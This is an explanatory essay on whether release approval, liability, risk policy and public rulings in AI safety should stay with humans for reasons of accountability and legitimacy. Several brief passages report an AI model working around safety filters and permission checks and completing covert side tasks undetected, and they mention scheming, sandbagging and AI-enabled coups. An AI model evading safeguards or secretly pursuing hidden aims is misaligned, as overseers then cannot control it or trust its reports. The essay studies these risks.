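# Accountability and legitimacy as reasons to keep some AI safety tasks human

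## What does it mean to say that a safety task must stay human?

AI safety is the work of finding out how AI systems could cause serious harm and preventing it. Developers already give parts of this work to AI systems, and as those systems improve, people disagree about which parts, if any, humans should keep. Some arguments for keeping tasks human are based on accountability and legitimacy. Someone is accountable for a decision if they must explain it to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide for others, which is separate from how good the decision is. For either reason, a task might have to stay with a person even if an AI system would do it better.

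These arguments can easily confuse whether a person must be responsible for a decision with whether a person must do the work behind it. An editor answers in court for articles that reporters wrote, and a minister answers to parliament for forecasts that civil servants calculated. Most people accept this arrangement, though they may disagree about how much of the article the editor should have read.

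### How a model reaches release

The disputed tasks mostly concern the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Procedures differ between companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The card is more than 200 pages long.

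Testing starts during training. Researchers take snapshots of the model and measure, among other things, how much it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Some snapshots lack the safeguards that make a model refuse, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Human experts also worked with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

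Researchers also study whether the model lies, evades monitoring or exceeds its permissions. Monitoring inside the company detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. Then testers inside and outside the company try to defeat the safeguards, mainly classifiers, programs that screen exchanges and block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators' findings also inform the launch decision.

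Anthropic reports the results in two kinds of document. It publishes a system card with each release and, at intervals, a risk report that assesses the dangers of all its models together and justifies the decision to proceed.

The decision comes last. In its April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it makes this decision. Subject experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and the material goes to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how the new model changes the existing analysis of risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but conceded that this conclusion "involves judgment calls". The model had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests, so the assessment had to rely on noisy trends and staff impressions. Anthropic then had to decide how to release the model. It gave access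 only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence, although its safety policy did not require this restriction.

### Three reasons for keeping a task human

People give three different reasons for leaving steps like these to humans: AI cannot do them, AI cannot be trusted to do them, or they require a person no matter what AI can do.

The simplest reason to keep a safety task human is that AI can't do it well enough, but that reason lasts only as long as the incapacity does. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was not close to substituting for its research scientists, especially the senior ones, but nobody would expect that to hold for every later model. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), an analysis of companies run by software, applies the same reasoning to boards of directors. It argues that boards stay essential only while humans are superior or at least competitive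 at some tasks, including monitoring, and that the erosion of their oversight is just a matter of time.

People may distrust an AI even if it is able to do a safety task. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws this distinction in an essay on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. He separates AI that cannot match top human experts from AI that can, but whose developers fail to draw out the ability safely. In the second case, the AI might be scheming, meaning that it secretly seeks power and sabotages or withholds research to that end. Or it might have no such aim, but people still cannot tell its good research from its bad. Anthropic counted Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which gives some ground for worry. Distrust can also fade if methods of checking improve.

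Arguments from accountability and legitimacy concern only the remaining reason. One way to isolate it is to imagine an AI system that does the task better than any person and that everyone has good grounds to trust, and then ask whether a person should still do it. If not, the original worry was about competence or trust. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" to mean the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in the safety or quality of the research. A company could pass that point and still need a person to approve every release for the sake of accountability or legitimacy.

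In practice, writers mix the reasons. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) groups under one heading jobs where the law demands human accountability and jobs where the consequences of an AI failure would be too serious. The worry about failure shrinks as failures become rarer, but the legal demand for accountability does not. For example, AI can already draft a company's accounts, but only a chartered accountant can certify them, and more accurate drafts don't change that rule.

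### Institutional authority

Labour economists call this kind of reservation "institutional authority". *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) splits 19,281 occupational tasks into 99,157 smaller steps. Three language models then rated every step against four stages of AI, from early machine learning to agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. For one rating, the models judged whether a person keeps the advantage over AI, and could choose among four grounds for it, which were physical presence, personal relationships, tacit expertise and institutional authority.

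Institutional authority applies where a legal, professional or social framework requires or strongly expects a human in the role before others will accept the result. In the hard form, a law or regulation requires a responsible person, such as a physician to sign a diagnosis, a judge to issue a ruling or an engineer to stamp structural plans. In the soft form, no law requires a person but the audience does, as when a chief executive presents earnings to shareholders or a member of the clergy conducts a ceremony. (Dominski and colleagues also class an elected official's vote as soft, which seems wrong, since the law reserves that vote for the official.) Under this definition, AI can do all the underlying work as long as a human takes responsibility for the decision and bears the consequences, or is present where the audience expects one.

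Their worked example is a tax return in six steps. One of the raters, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged that agents could gather the documents, compute the tax, enter the data and review the finished return without a person. Those four steps take 80 percent of the time. Talking to the client (12 percent) and authorizing the return for submission (8 percent) stayed human at every stage. So the person who authorizes the return, and is responsible for it, may have neither prepared nor reviewed it.

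But the survival of that 8 percent reflects what Dominski and colleagues told the raters. Their description of agents said that agents cannot replace tasks requiring licensure, legal authority or fiduciary responsibility. Their instructions also told the raters to judge by current institutions, while noting that a change in the law could shift the category. The ratings therefore show where rules and customs reserve a step for people, not whether those rules are good. Some rules may reserve a step for people by accident. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* describes an Indian road statute that predates the standard levels of vehicle automation and effectively rules out fully driverless cars because it assumes a driver is in control.

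### Four kinds of safety task

A non-delegable decision is one that a law or a company reserves for people, no matter how capable the AI is. In AI safety, four kinds of decisions are candidates.

Release sign-off is the formal approval a model needs before it can be released, as when a company officer approves a launch after reading the risk assessment. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) place safety-critical engineering releases alongside medical sign-off and judicial decisions in a class they call "accountability-terminal". Where the governing rules require an answerable person, a human gives the final approval even if machines do the routine checking. In their view, the signer needs the evidence, the time and the power to refuse, not just a job title.

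A liability-bearing judgment exposes someone to a legal duty to pay, or to punishment, if it causes harm or breaks a rule. Like a chartered accountant, an outside auditor makes such a judgment when certifying that a developer followed its own safety policy.

Value-laden policy choices determine how much risk is acceptable and what to give up for safety. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin on cybersecurity, knowing that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests. Testing can count blocked harmless requests and prevented attacks, but it can't determine how many blocked requests are worth accepting to prevent one attack. Similarly, Li and colleagues would have AI analyze and advise on research agendas and policy goals, while an authorized person or institution decides.

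Public-facing governance decisions belong to bodies that act in the public's name. For example, an agency might hold a hearing and then rule on whether a company may deploy a model. Those bound by the ruling may want to know who made it and how to contest it.

Accountability is the main reason to keep sign-off and liability human, and legitimacy is the main reason to keep policy choices and public rulings human. But a single act can fall into several of these categories. An officer who approves a model's launch, for example, also makes a policy choice about how much risk from that model the public will bear.

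Li and colleagues also draw a useful distinction between the authority to decide and the job of checking. Their formal result concerns checking. Two runs of an AI system can leave identical records even though the system kept to its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. Telling the runs apart requires information from outside the record, but a person need not supply it. For example, a program can search the literature to find out whether a paper in a bibliography exists. In their account, people become necessary only for the question of who may set or revise the system's goal. Li and colleagues call this question normative and answer it from the premise that AI systems serve human purposes. The case for human approval as such rests on that premise, and the formal result does not support it. They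 leave it to society to judge whether the people setting the goal have the right to set it.

### New tasks that exist because of a rule

Reserving decisions for people also affects how much work is left for them. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but technology also creates new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the resulting gain to labour the reinstatement effect. In their framework, new tasks always raise the demand for labour and labour's share of income, which offsets some of the loss from automation but may not keep pace with it. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

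*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and lists 17 occupations in which these agents create new demand for people. Five are in AI operation and oversight. Others, such as AI compliance officer and algorithmic accountability manager, arise from the gap between regulation and technology. The list is mostly a forecast, though several of the roles had begun to appear in the labour market by early 2026.

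People are usually given a new task because they do it better or more cheaply than machines. When the law requires a human, the employer must give the task to a person regardless of who does it better. Better AI does not remove such a task, but a single amendment to the law can abolish it at once. The requirement also does not guarantee much work. If the rule demands only a signature, an employer can comply by having one person sign once, whether the signature covers one page or a thousand.

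A duty to verify requires more than that. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes law and healthcare as fields where AI speeds up drafting while professionals must still check the result, which it calls "legally non-discretionary verification labor". These fields already required verification before AI, however. According to the paper, the main change is that drafting takes less time, so checking makes up a larger share of the remaining work. Professionals may not spend any more hours checking than they did before.

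### One officer and 40 claims

A hypothetical company is about to release a model. AI agents run the tests, analyse the results and write the risk assessment, which contains 40 claims. Under company rules, one officer must approve the assessment before the release. The officer approves it, and the company releases the model.

The claims would resemble those in a real system card and would need different kinds of checking. Some are measurements, such as a score of 0.81 on a virology task. Some are reports of absence, as when Anthropic stated that its monitoring had found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Some are interpretations, as when Anthropic classed one test of influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling. A few are overall judgments, such as that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is "low", up from "very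 low".

Even if each claim has a 98 percent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are correct is only about 45 percent (0.98^40), so the officer would probably have at least one error to find. Reading the document carefully will not always expose it because, as Li and colleagues point out, the same sentence can appear whether the agents ran the test properly or botched it. The officer would have to open the logs, rerun the test or consult someone with independent knowledge of it. At a quarter of an hour per claim, checking all 40 would take ten hours.

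One officer might spend hours checking the safety assessment, dispute the reading of an ambiguous result and send the assessment back. Another might glance at the summary and give nominal approval, meaning he would have signed whatever the agents had written. In both cases, the company could truthfully report that a human approved the release, and outsiders would know whom to hold responsible, but only the first officer tried to find out whether the assessment was true. If a rule requires a person to approve releases, does that person's role amount to research?

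## Why can an AI system not answer for a decision?

A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and should therefore make no management decisions. Organisations now let computers make high-stakes decisions in more and more fields, according to *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. The slide also skips some steps. Applied to the release of an AI model, the full argument runs like this:

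1. Nobody should release a potentially dangerous model unless someone will answer for the decision.
2. Answering for a decision means explaining it, taking questions about it and facing consequences if others judge it badly.
3. An AI system cannot face consequences.
4. If an AI system makes the decision, the people who built or deployed it cannot fairly answer in its place, because they did not control what it decided.
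5. So a person must make the decision.

People often forget that the argument depends on the claim that an AI system's builders and deployers cannot fairly answer for it. If they could, a company could let an AI approve its releases and have the chief executive answer to the regulator when a release went wrong.

### What answering involves

The definition of accountability in this debate comes largely from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens calls the party that must explain itself the "actor" and the party that questions and judges it the "forum". The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

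This definition excludes several things people often call accountability. Publishing documents is only transparency, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consulting the public before a decision is participation, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. A system card on a company's website becomes part of accountability only when a board, regulator or court can question the company about it and act on the answers.

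Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Some think the actor only has to report, justify and debate. Bovens thinks sanctions must at least be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because a minister may have to resign without breaking any law, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can still get victims redress. A forum can also impose a consequence by vetoing or amending the decision.

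An AI system can already supply some of this by keeping records, possibly better ones than people do. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US defence institute, makes this case for military command. Outsiders have always struggled to reconstruct the decisions of commanders under stress, because memory, fear and time pressure get in the way. An AI-enabled system can log the information it considered and the options it rejected. The paper argues that such a log gives a court evidence against the commander, and doesn't propose that the system take the commander's place.

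An AI system can also answer a forum's questions for as long as the forum wants to ask them. Its answers may not describe how it actually reached the decision, but that is a separate problem of trust. A forum can judge an AI's decision, too. A regulator could find that an AI system approved a release on weak evidence, just as it could find that a human officer did.

An AI system cannot easily bear the consequences of a decision, because today it has no money, office or liberty to lose. In *Killer Robots*, an article about autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) considers whether this could change. He imagines docking a robot's wages, restraining it, damaging it or destroying it, and argues that none of this is punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that people take seriously. If an inquiry later cleared the robot, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged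 it. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. He adds that a machine that did would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing by sending it to die in place of soldiers.

Sparrow's standard is too strict for accountability in Bovens's sense, because Bovens counts organisations as actors and companies can't suffer either. A company can still face consequences because it has money, contracts and a reputation of its own. AI systems lack these because of how the law now treats them, so the claim that an AI cannot face consequences may stop being true if the law changes.

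A developer could retrain or withdraw a model that decides badly, and this would serve one of the purposes by which Bovens evaluates accountability, learning from mistakes. But it would not hold the model to account, just as engineers who repair a bridge don't hold the bridge to account. Someone who lost a relative when the bridge collapsed would still want to know who had decided that it was safe.

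### The responsibility gap

The claim that builders and deployers cannot fairly answer for an AI system comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from a common principle of fairness, that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives.

Ordinary machines fit this principle well. The manual specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's account, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator.

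Machines that learn while they work break this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings to the building's traffic. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise total waiting time, but that doesn't help the executive. The mistake also doesn't show that anyone built the lift badly, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Nobody had enough control to be responsible, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

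Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, a court would try him for a war crime.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the aircraft itself could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices trace back to them. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire, and armies prefer to hold the officer responsible. But artillery doesn't choose its targets, and if the aircraft really does, Sparrow thinks it becomes unfair at some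 point to blame the officer. Nobody can punish the aircraft either. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders don't fully control them but who are too young to bear the blame themselves.

Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and should adapt its morals and laws to them. But Sparrow thinks that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because an army owes it to the people it kills, and to their relatives, to ensure that someone can be responsible for each death.

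Only Sparrow's conclusion would keep AI systems from approving releases, and he bases it on the ethics of war. It applies to AI safety if the public is owed something similar, which seems plausible for severe harms. People killed with the help of a released model would usually have had no say in its release, and their families could reasonably ask who allowed it and why.

### Is there really a gap?

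In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts writers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think they matter.

Himmelreich (2019) disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Roughly, on his account, a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from giving an order but not from withholding it, and if this holds across similar situations. The order doesn't have to mention the outcome, so a commander who could have kept the aircraft on the ground had control over whether the soldiers died. Matthias makes a similar concession in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings.

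Himmelreich sets aside the question of knowledge, which leaves the commander an excuse, since he may have had no reason to expect an atrocity. A company releasing an AI model has less of an excuse, because it can hardly claim not to know about a danger described in its own risk report.

But if Himmelreich is right that there is no responsibility gap, the argument for human approval gets weaker. A board that let an AI system approve releases could have kept the decision for itself, so by his standard the board would control the outcome and could answer for it.

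Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies more broadly that the gap exists. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to scale back or stop AI and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adjust to new technology. But such a practice can also adjust badly, because people who are uncomfortable having nobody to blame may blame whoever was closest to the machine.

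In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. He considers choices in which every option sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor who has two dying patients and one ventilator must choose between them, and may feel the burden of that choice for years. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that burden. This is more appealing for the ventilator than for a model release. A developer can usually delay or restrict a release, and is pursuing it partly for its own benefit, so there is no obvious reason to spare the developer the burden of having chosen.

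Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a volunteer of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. They call this a "blank check". The volunteer need have no other connection to the machine's actions. His consent makes it much less unfair to blame him, and the public gets somebody to blame. But he can explain only why he agreed to take the blame, so the public learns little about why the machine acted as it did. If accountability required only that a person bear the consequences, a company could meet the requirement by paying a volunteer who had never read a risk assessment.

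### Companies, insurance and machines with money

A forum often cannot find the responsible individual even when no AI is involved. Many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, and some of them leave before the results appear. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to respond. The forum can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual according to what they did.

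Courts in most Western countries can hold organisations liable, including for what their AI systems do. Li and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline did not allow this, and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They report that the tribunal rejected this argument. The passenger didn't have to find an employee who had written or approved the chatbot's statement.

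A company can therefore answer for an AI's decision without any named person having made it. This considerably weakens the argument for human sign-off. Its defenders can reply that a company cannot go to prison and that a fine may fall on shareholders and staff who had nothing to do with the decision. Bovens considers individual accountability morally better because it ties the penalty to each person's actual contribution, as medical tribunals do when they establish how far a particular doctor fell short. Defenders can also argue that people take more care when they are personally at risk, though that is an empirical claim. These replies give reasons to prefer a named person, but they don't show that accountability is impossible without one.

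Insurance can pay victims without identifying anyone at fault. Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxation to spread the cost of blameless accidents. Strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm even if it was not careless, has a similar effect. For small and frequent harms, such as wrong fares or late lifts, compensation may be all that victims want. But victims can be paid without anyone explaining why a company released a model. The payment may also fall far short of the damage, since a catastrophe could cost more than the developer and its insurers own.

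The most radical option is to give AI systems legal status and assets, so that they have something to lose. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they caused. But in a 2020 resolution on civil liability, Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, partly to give them a reason to cooperate with people.

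The US states of Idaho (in 2022) and Utah (in 2024) passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and features of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

If an AI system had legal status, a court could take its money, which would weaken the claim that it cannot face consequences. But a fine gives the system a reason to be careful only if it acts to keep its money. Legal status could also protect developers who should be liable. A developer could give an AI system a small fund, let it make the dangerous decisions, and refuse to pay more when the fund ran out. People can use ordinary companies in a similar way, but courts can sometimes hold those who run them personally liable.

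### The moral crumple zone

The responsibility gap is the worry that there will be nobody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite problem, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

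In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Investigators found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Yet within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver was partly to blame, because she had been looking down before the crash. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

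Aviation shows how rules can produce the same result. A decades-old US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. Alarms confused the crew, they stalled the plane, and all 228 people aboard died. Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. So when the combination of pilot and software fails, only the pilot can officially have malfunctioned. American news reports on the crash focused on the crew and mentioned further down that Airbus had already started replacing that type of sensor.

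Elish's cases show that the human nearest to an accident sometimes gets the blame, but not how often, and she includes an exception. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already faulted the manufacturer when the story became public. Whether the nearest human gets the blame depends partly on how soon the public hears of an accident and on what the operator could have known.

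An officer who signs a safety assessment written by AI agents could easily end up in the safety driver's position. The agents would have done the work, but the rule would name him, and he would be the obvious person to blame if a claim proved false. The usual remedy is to make responsibility match control. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) would give the responsible person evidence, authority, understanding suited to the role and a chance to respond. They add that ignorance is not always an excuse, because an organisation may have a duty to find out.

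The right to refuse gives the officer some control, but perhaps not enough. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how much the human can affect the result. In its example of a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject the proposed route is doing "trivial monitoring". Picking from several routes at the end is an "endpoint action", and exchanging questions and answers with the planner along the way is "involved interaction". An officer who can only approve or block a release falls under trivial monitoring, even though blocking it could matter enormously. More involvement would give the officer more control, but Chiodo and colleagues warn that it also makes the process harder to predict and explain, which is a problem for an officer whose job is to explain it.

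Sparrow recognized that giving a human the final decision might not solve his problem. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer marks each aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if he fires on a friend that the computer marked as a foe, it is unclear how far he is responsible. The same goes for an officer who approves a release because AI agents reported that the model was safe. If lack of control makes it unfair to blame a board for an AI's decision, it also makes it unfair to blame an officer who merely relies on an AI's findings, even if the officer signed the approval.

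Matthias rejects the proposal that a human expert verify the machine's results and take responsibility for them. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He argues that if every such machine came with an expert, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow expects combat to become too fast for human approval. These objections have little force for model releases, where a company can wait a day while an officer spends ten hours on 40 claims. Matthias's other objection is more serious. He argues that people cannot supervise a machine that knows more than they do.

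### Must the person who answers examine the work?

Under what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, ministers answer for work they never examine. The person at the top takes all the blame from outside the organisation and can then hold subordinates to account within it. So having to answer for work does not, in general, mean having to check it.

A minister can rely on civil servants partly because they have careers to lose if they mislead him. An officer whose staff are AI agents can correct them or switch them off, but cannot hold them to account in the same way. His reliance on them needs some other justification, such as tests of how often their claims turn out to be true. Somebody must run those tests or check that they were sound, but that person need not be the officer, and the tests need not cover the particular assessment he is relying on.

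What the officer has to know also depends on what the forum will ask. He could explain why he believed a claim by saying that he reran the virology test and got the same score, or explain why he believed the agents by saying that independent checks found them right 98 percent of the time. Doctors rely on laboratories for the second kind of reason, and few people object. A regulator might accept it for routine measurements but reject it for the judgment that catastrophic risk is low.

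In some arrangements, nobody asks for a justification of the decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) used Bovens's account to rate six AI governance arrangements on whether a forum can get information, demand justification and impose consequences. The ratings are one analyst's judgment. Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong, because the agency reviews devices before sale and can order recalls. He rated the use of risk-scoring software in American criminal sentencing as strained. A human judge passes every sentence, but the software's workings are protected as trade secrets, and neither its maker nor the jurisdiction has to justify its errors before a structured forum.

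The accountability argument therefore shows only that some person or company must answer for a release, which is less than people often claim. If a named officer must answer, fairness requires that he could have examined the evidence and refused, but not that he examine every claim himself. He has good reason to read the logs if he expects a regulator to ask detailed questions, but can sign without reading them if he expects to be asked only for his name.

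## Why should it matter who decides if an AI would decide better?

Suppose a government agency must rule on whether a company may release a new model. The agency has an AI system that has made fewer mistakes on past cases than any official. To meet the demand for accountability, the agency promises to answer to parliament for whatever the system decides and to compensate anyone harmed. Many people would still object that the decision lacks legitimacy, because nobody gave a machine the right to rule on risks they will have to live with.

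We can say an AI makes fewer mistakes only after someone has decided what counts as a mistake. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines a "perfect AI" that carries out any specified task flawlessly but has no rightful authority to choose the purposes it serves or whose interests count. The example separates doing a task well from having the right to set it. But Yao defines the AI as lacking this authority, so the example can't show that an AI would lack it.

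### Results or procedure

Philosophers disagree about where the right to decide comes from. On instrumentalist views, it comes from results. Joseph Raz, the best-known defender of such a view, held that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment. By this standard, people would have good reason to obey an AI regulator if its rulings kept them safer than they could keep themselves.

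Proceduralists look at how the decision was made, and ask whether the people bound by it had a say, heard the reasons and could challenge it. The philosopher David Estlund replies to experts who think their knowledge entitles them to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Two of Rost's criteria for rating AI governance are procedural. The people bound by a decision must get reasons they could reasonably accept, and they must keep a practical power to challenge and override it. He rated the sentencing software as strained on both, as well as on accountability. The software predicts reoffending barely better than untrained volunteers do. Wisconsin's supreme court had ruled that judges could treat its scores only as advice and must receive written warnings about their limits. But defendants still couldn't inspect the software, so having a human judge did not solve the problem.

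Few people hold either view in its pure form. Tossing a coin treats everyone equally, but nobody would decide whether to approve a vaccine that way. Governing well also wouldn't make a usurper's rule legitimate. On a mixed view, better results count in the AI's favour and could in principle outweigh a loss of participation. For example, if an AI acting as regulator would block a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and human officials would allow it, many people could die because the decision was left to the officials.

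### The threat of algocracy

John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps, but in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) he argues that government by algorithm threatens legitimacy even if the algorithms work well. He holds that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Algorithms limit both, because people often cannot follow how they reach their results. As officials rely on them more, the public loses control over the decisions.

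He models the argument on Estlund's worry about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If some decisions are better than others, and some group is better at finding them, it seems that this group should rule. Estlund answers that people could reasonably reject any particular group of experts, since the experts may have biases that nobody has detected. The same answer applies to an AI system, but it is weaker if people can test the system far more thoroughly than they can test an expert.

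Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for example by having humans review them or by improving people's ability to understand them. He doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value. His argument is strongest where people currently take part in decisions. Very few people have ever taken part in a decision to release an AI model, so replacing a company officer with an AI system would reduce public participation only slightly.

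### Should those who judge be open to judgment?

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect the argument that humans catch errors machines miss to weaken as machines improve. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) defends human judgment on grounds that don't depend on results. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that they could one day be a defendant too. An AI system could never stand trial, so even an accurate verdict from it would not be a judgment among equals.

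The role-reversal argument fits criminal juries better than model releases. A company officer who approves a dangerous model would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else, while an AI system would not. But the officer may also own shares that gain from the release, and most of the people at risk don't. The argument would therefore favour a panel of ordinary citizens over a company officer.

### The non-delegable core

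Zeynep Engin and David Hand proposed in 2025 that some public decisions form a "non-delegable core". *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) places four kinds of decision in it: those that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. For these decisions, a person must be present in the act of deciding, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards isn't enough.

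In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues base their argument on authorisation instead, and take no position on what machines lack. In a parliamentary system, a citizen can trace a ruling from a civil servant to a minister, to parliament and to the voters, and can contest each link. If the chain ends in an AI system, they argue, it doesn't lead to a person. Having a second AI review the first makes the chain longer but still doesn't connect it to a person.

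Engin and colleagues assert the premise that authorisation is a relationship between humans more than they defend it. A parliament could pass a law authorising an AI system to rule on releases, and a citizen could trace every ruling to the members who voted for that law. They reply that the core consists of decisions that no law can settle in advance, so the legislators have not really made them. That is plausible for some rulings on AI models, though how many depends on how much the law leaves open.

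Some releases would belong in the core because they can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, though it can't undo harm the model has already done.

The core reserves only the decision for a person, so an AI can still do the work behind it. Engin and colleagues think that a government fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would clearly help. But they also see that the decision is hard to separate from the work. As a system gets better, officials have less basis for second-guessing it and more reason to defer to it, and "deference in governing decisions is delegation by another name".

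One example used to argue for keeping people involved is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. The government gradually removed human review, and hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful. It took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt shows the danger of removing people from a bad system, but not what would be lost by removing them from a system that decides better than they do.

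### The power to refuse

In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but public outcry forced the appointment of a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that advanced AI could remove this limit. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems would no longer have to persuade people to go along. Even if each system did its job better than the person it replaced, fewer people could stop whoever controlled the systems.

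Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. But whoever controls the training also controls which orders the systems refuse, and thousands of copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey. Human officials differ from one another, so an abusive order is more likely to reach someone who objects. Their independence also lets them obstruct good orders, as officials in the American South did when courts told them to desegregate schools.

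A company can refuse a government too. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, Anthropic resisted US government demands to use its models for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which would effectively have stopped agencies and contractors from doing business with it. A court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction.

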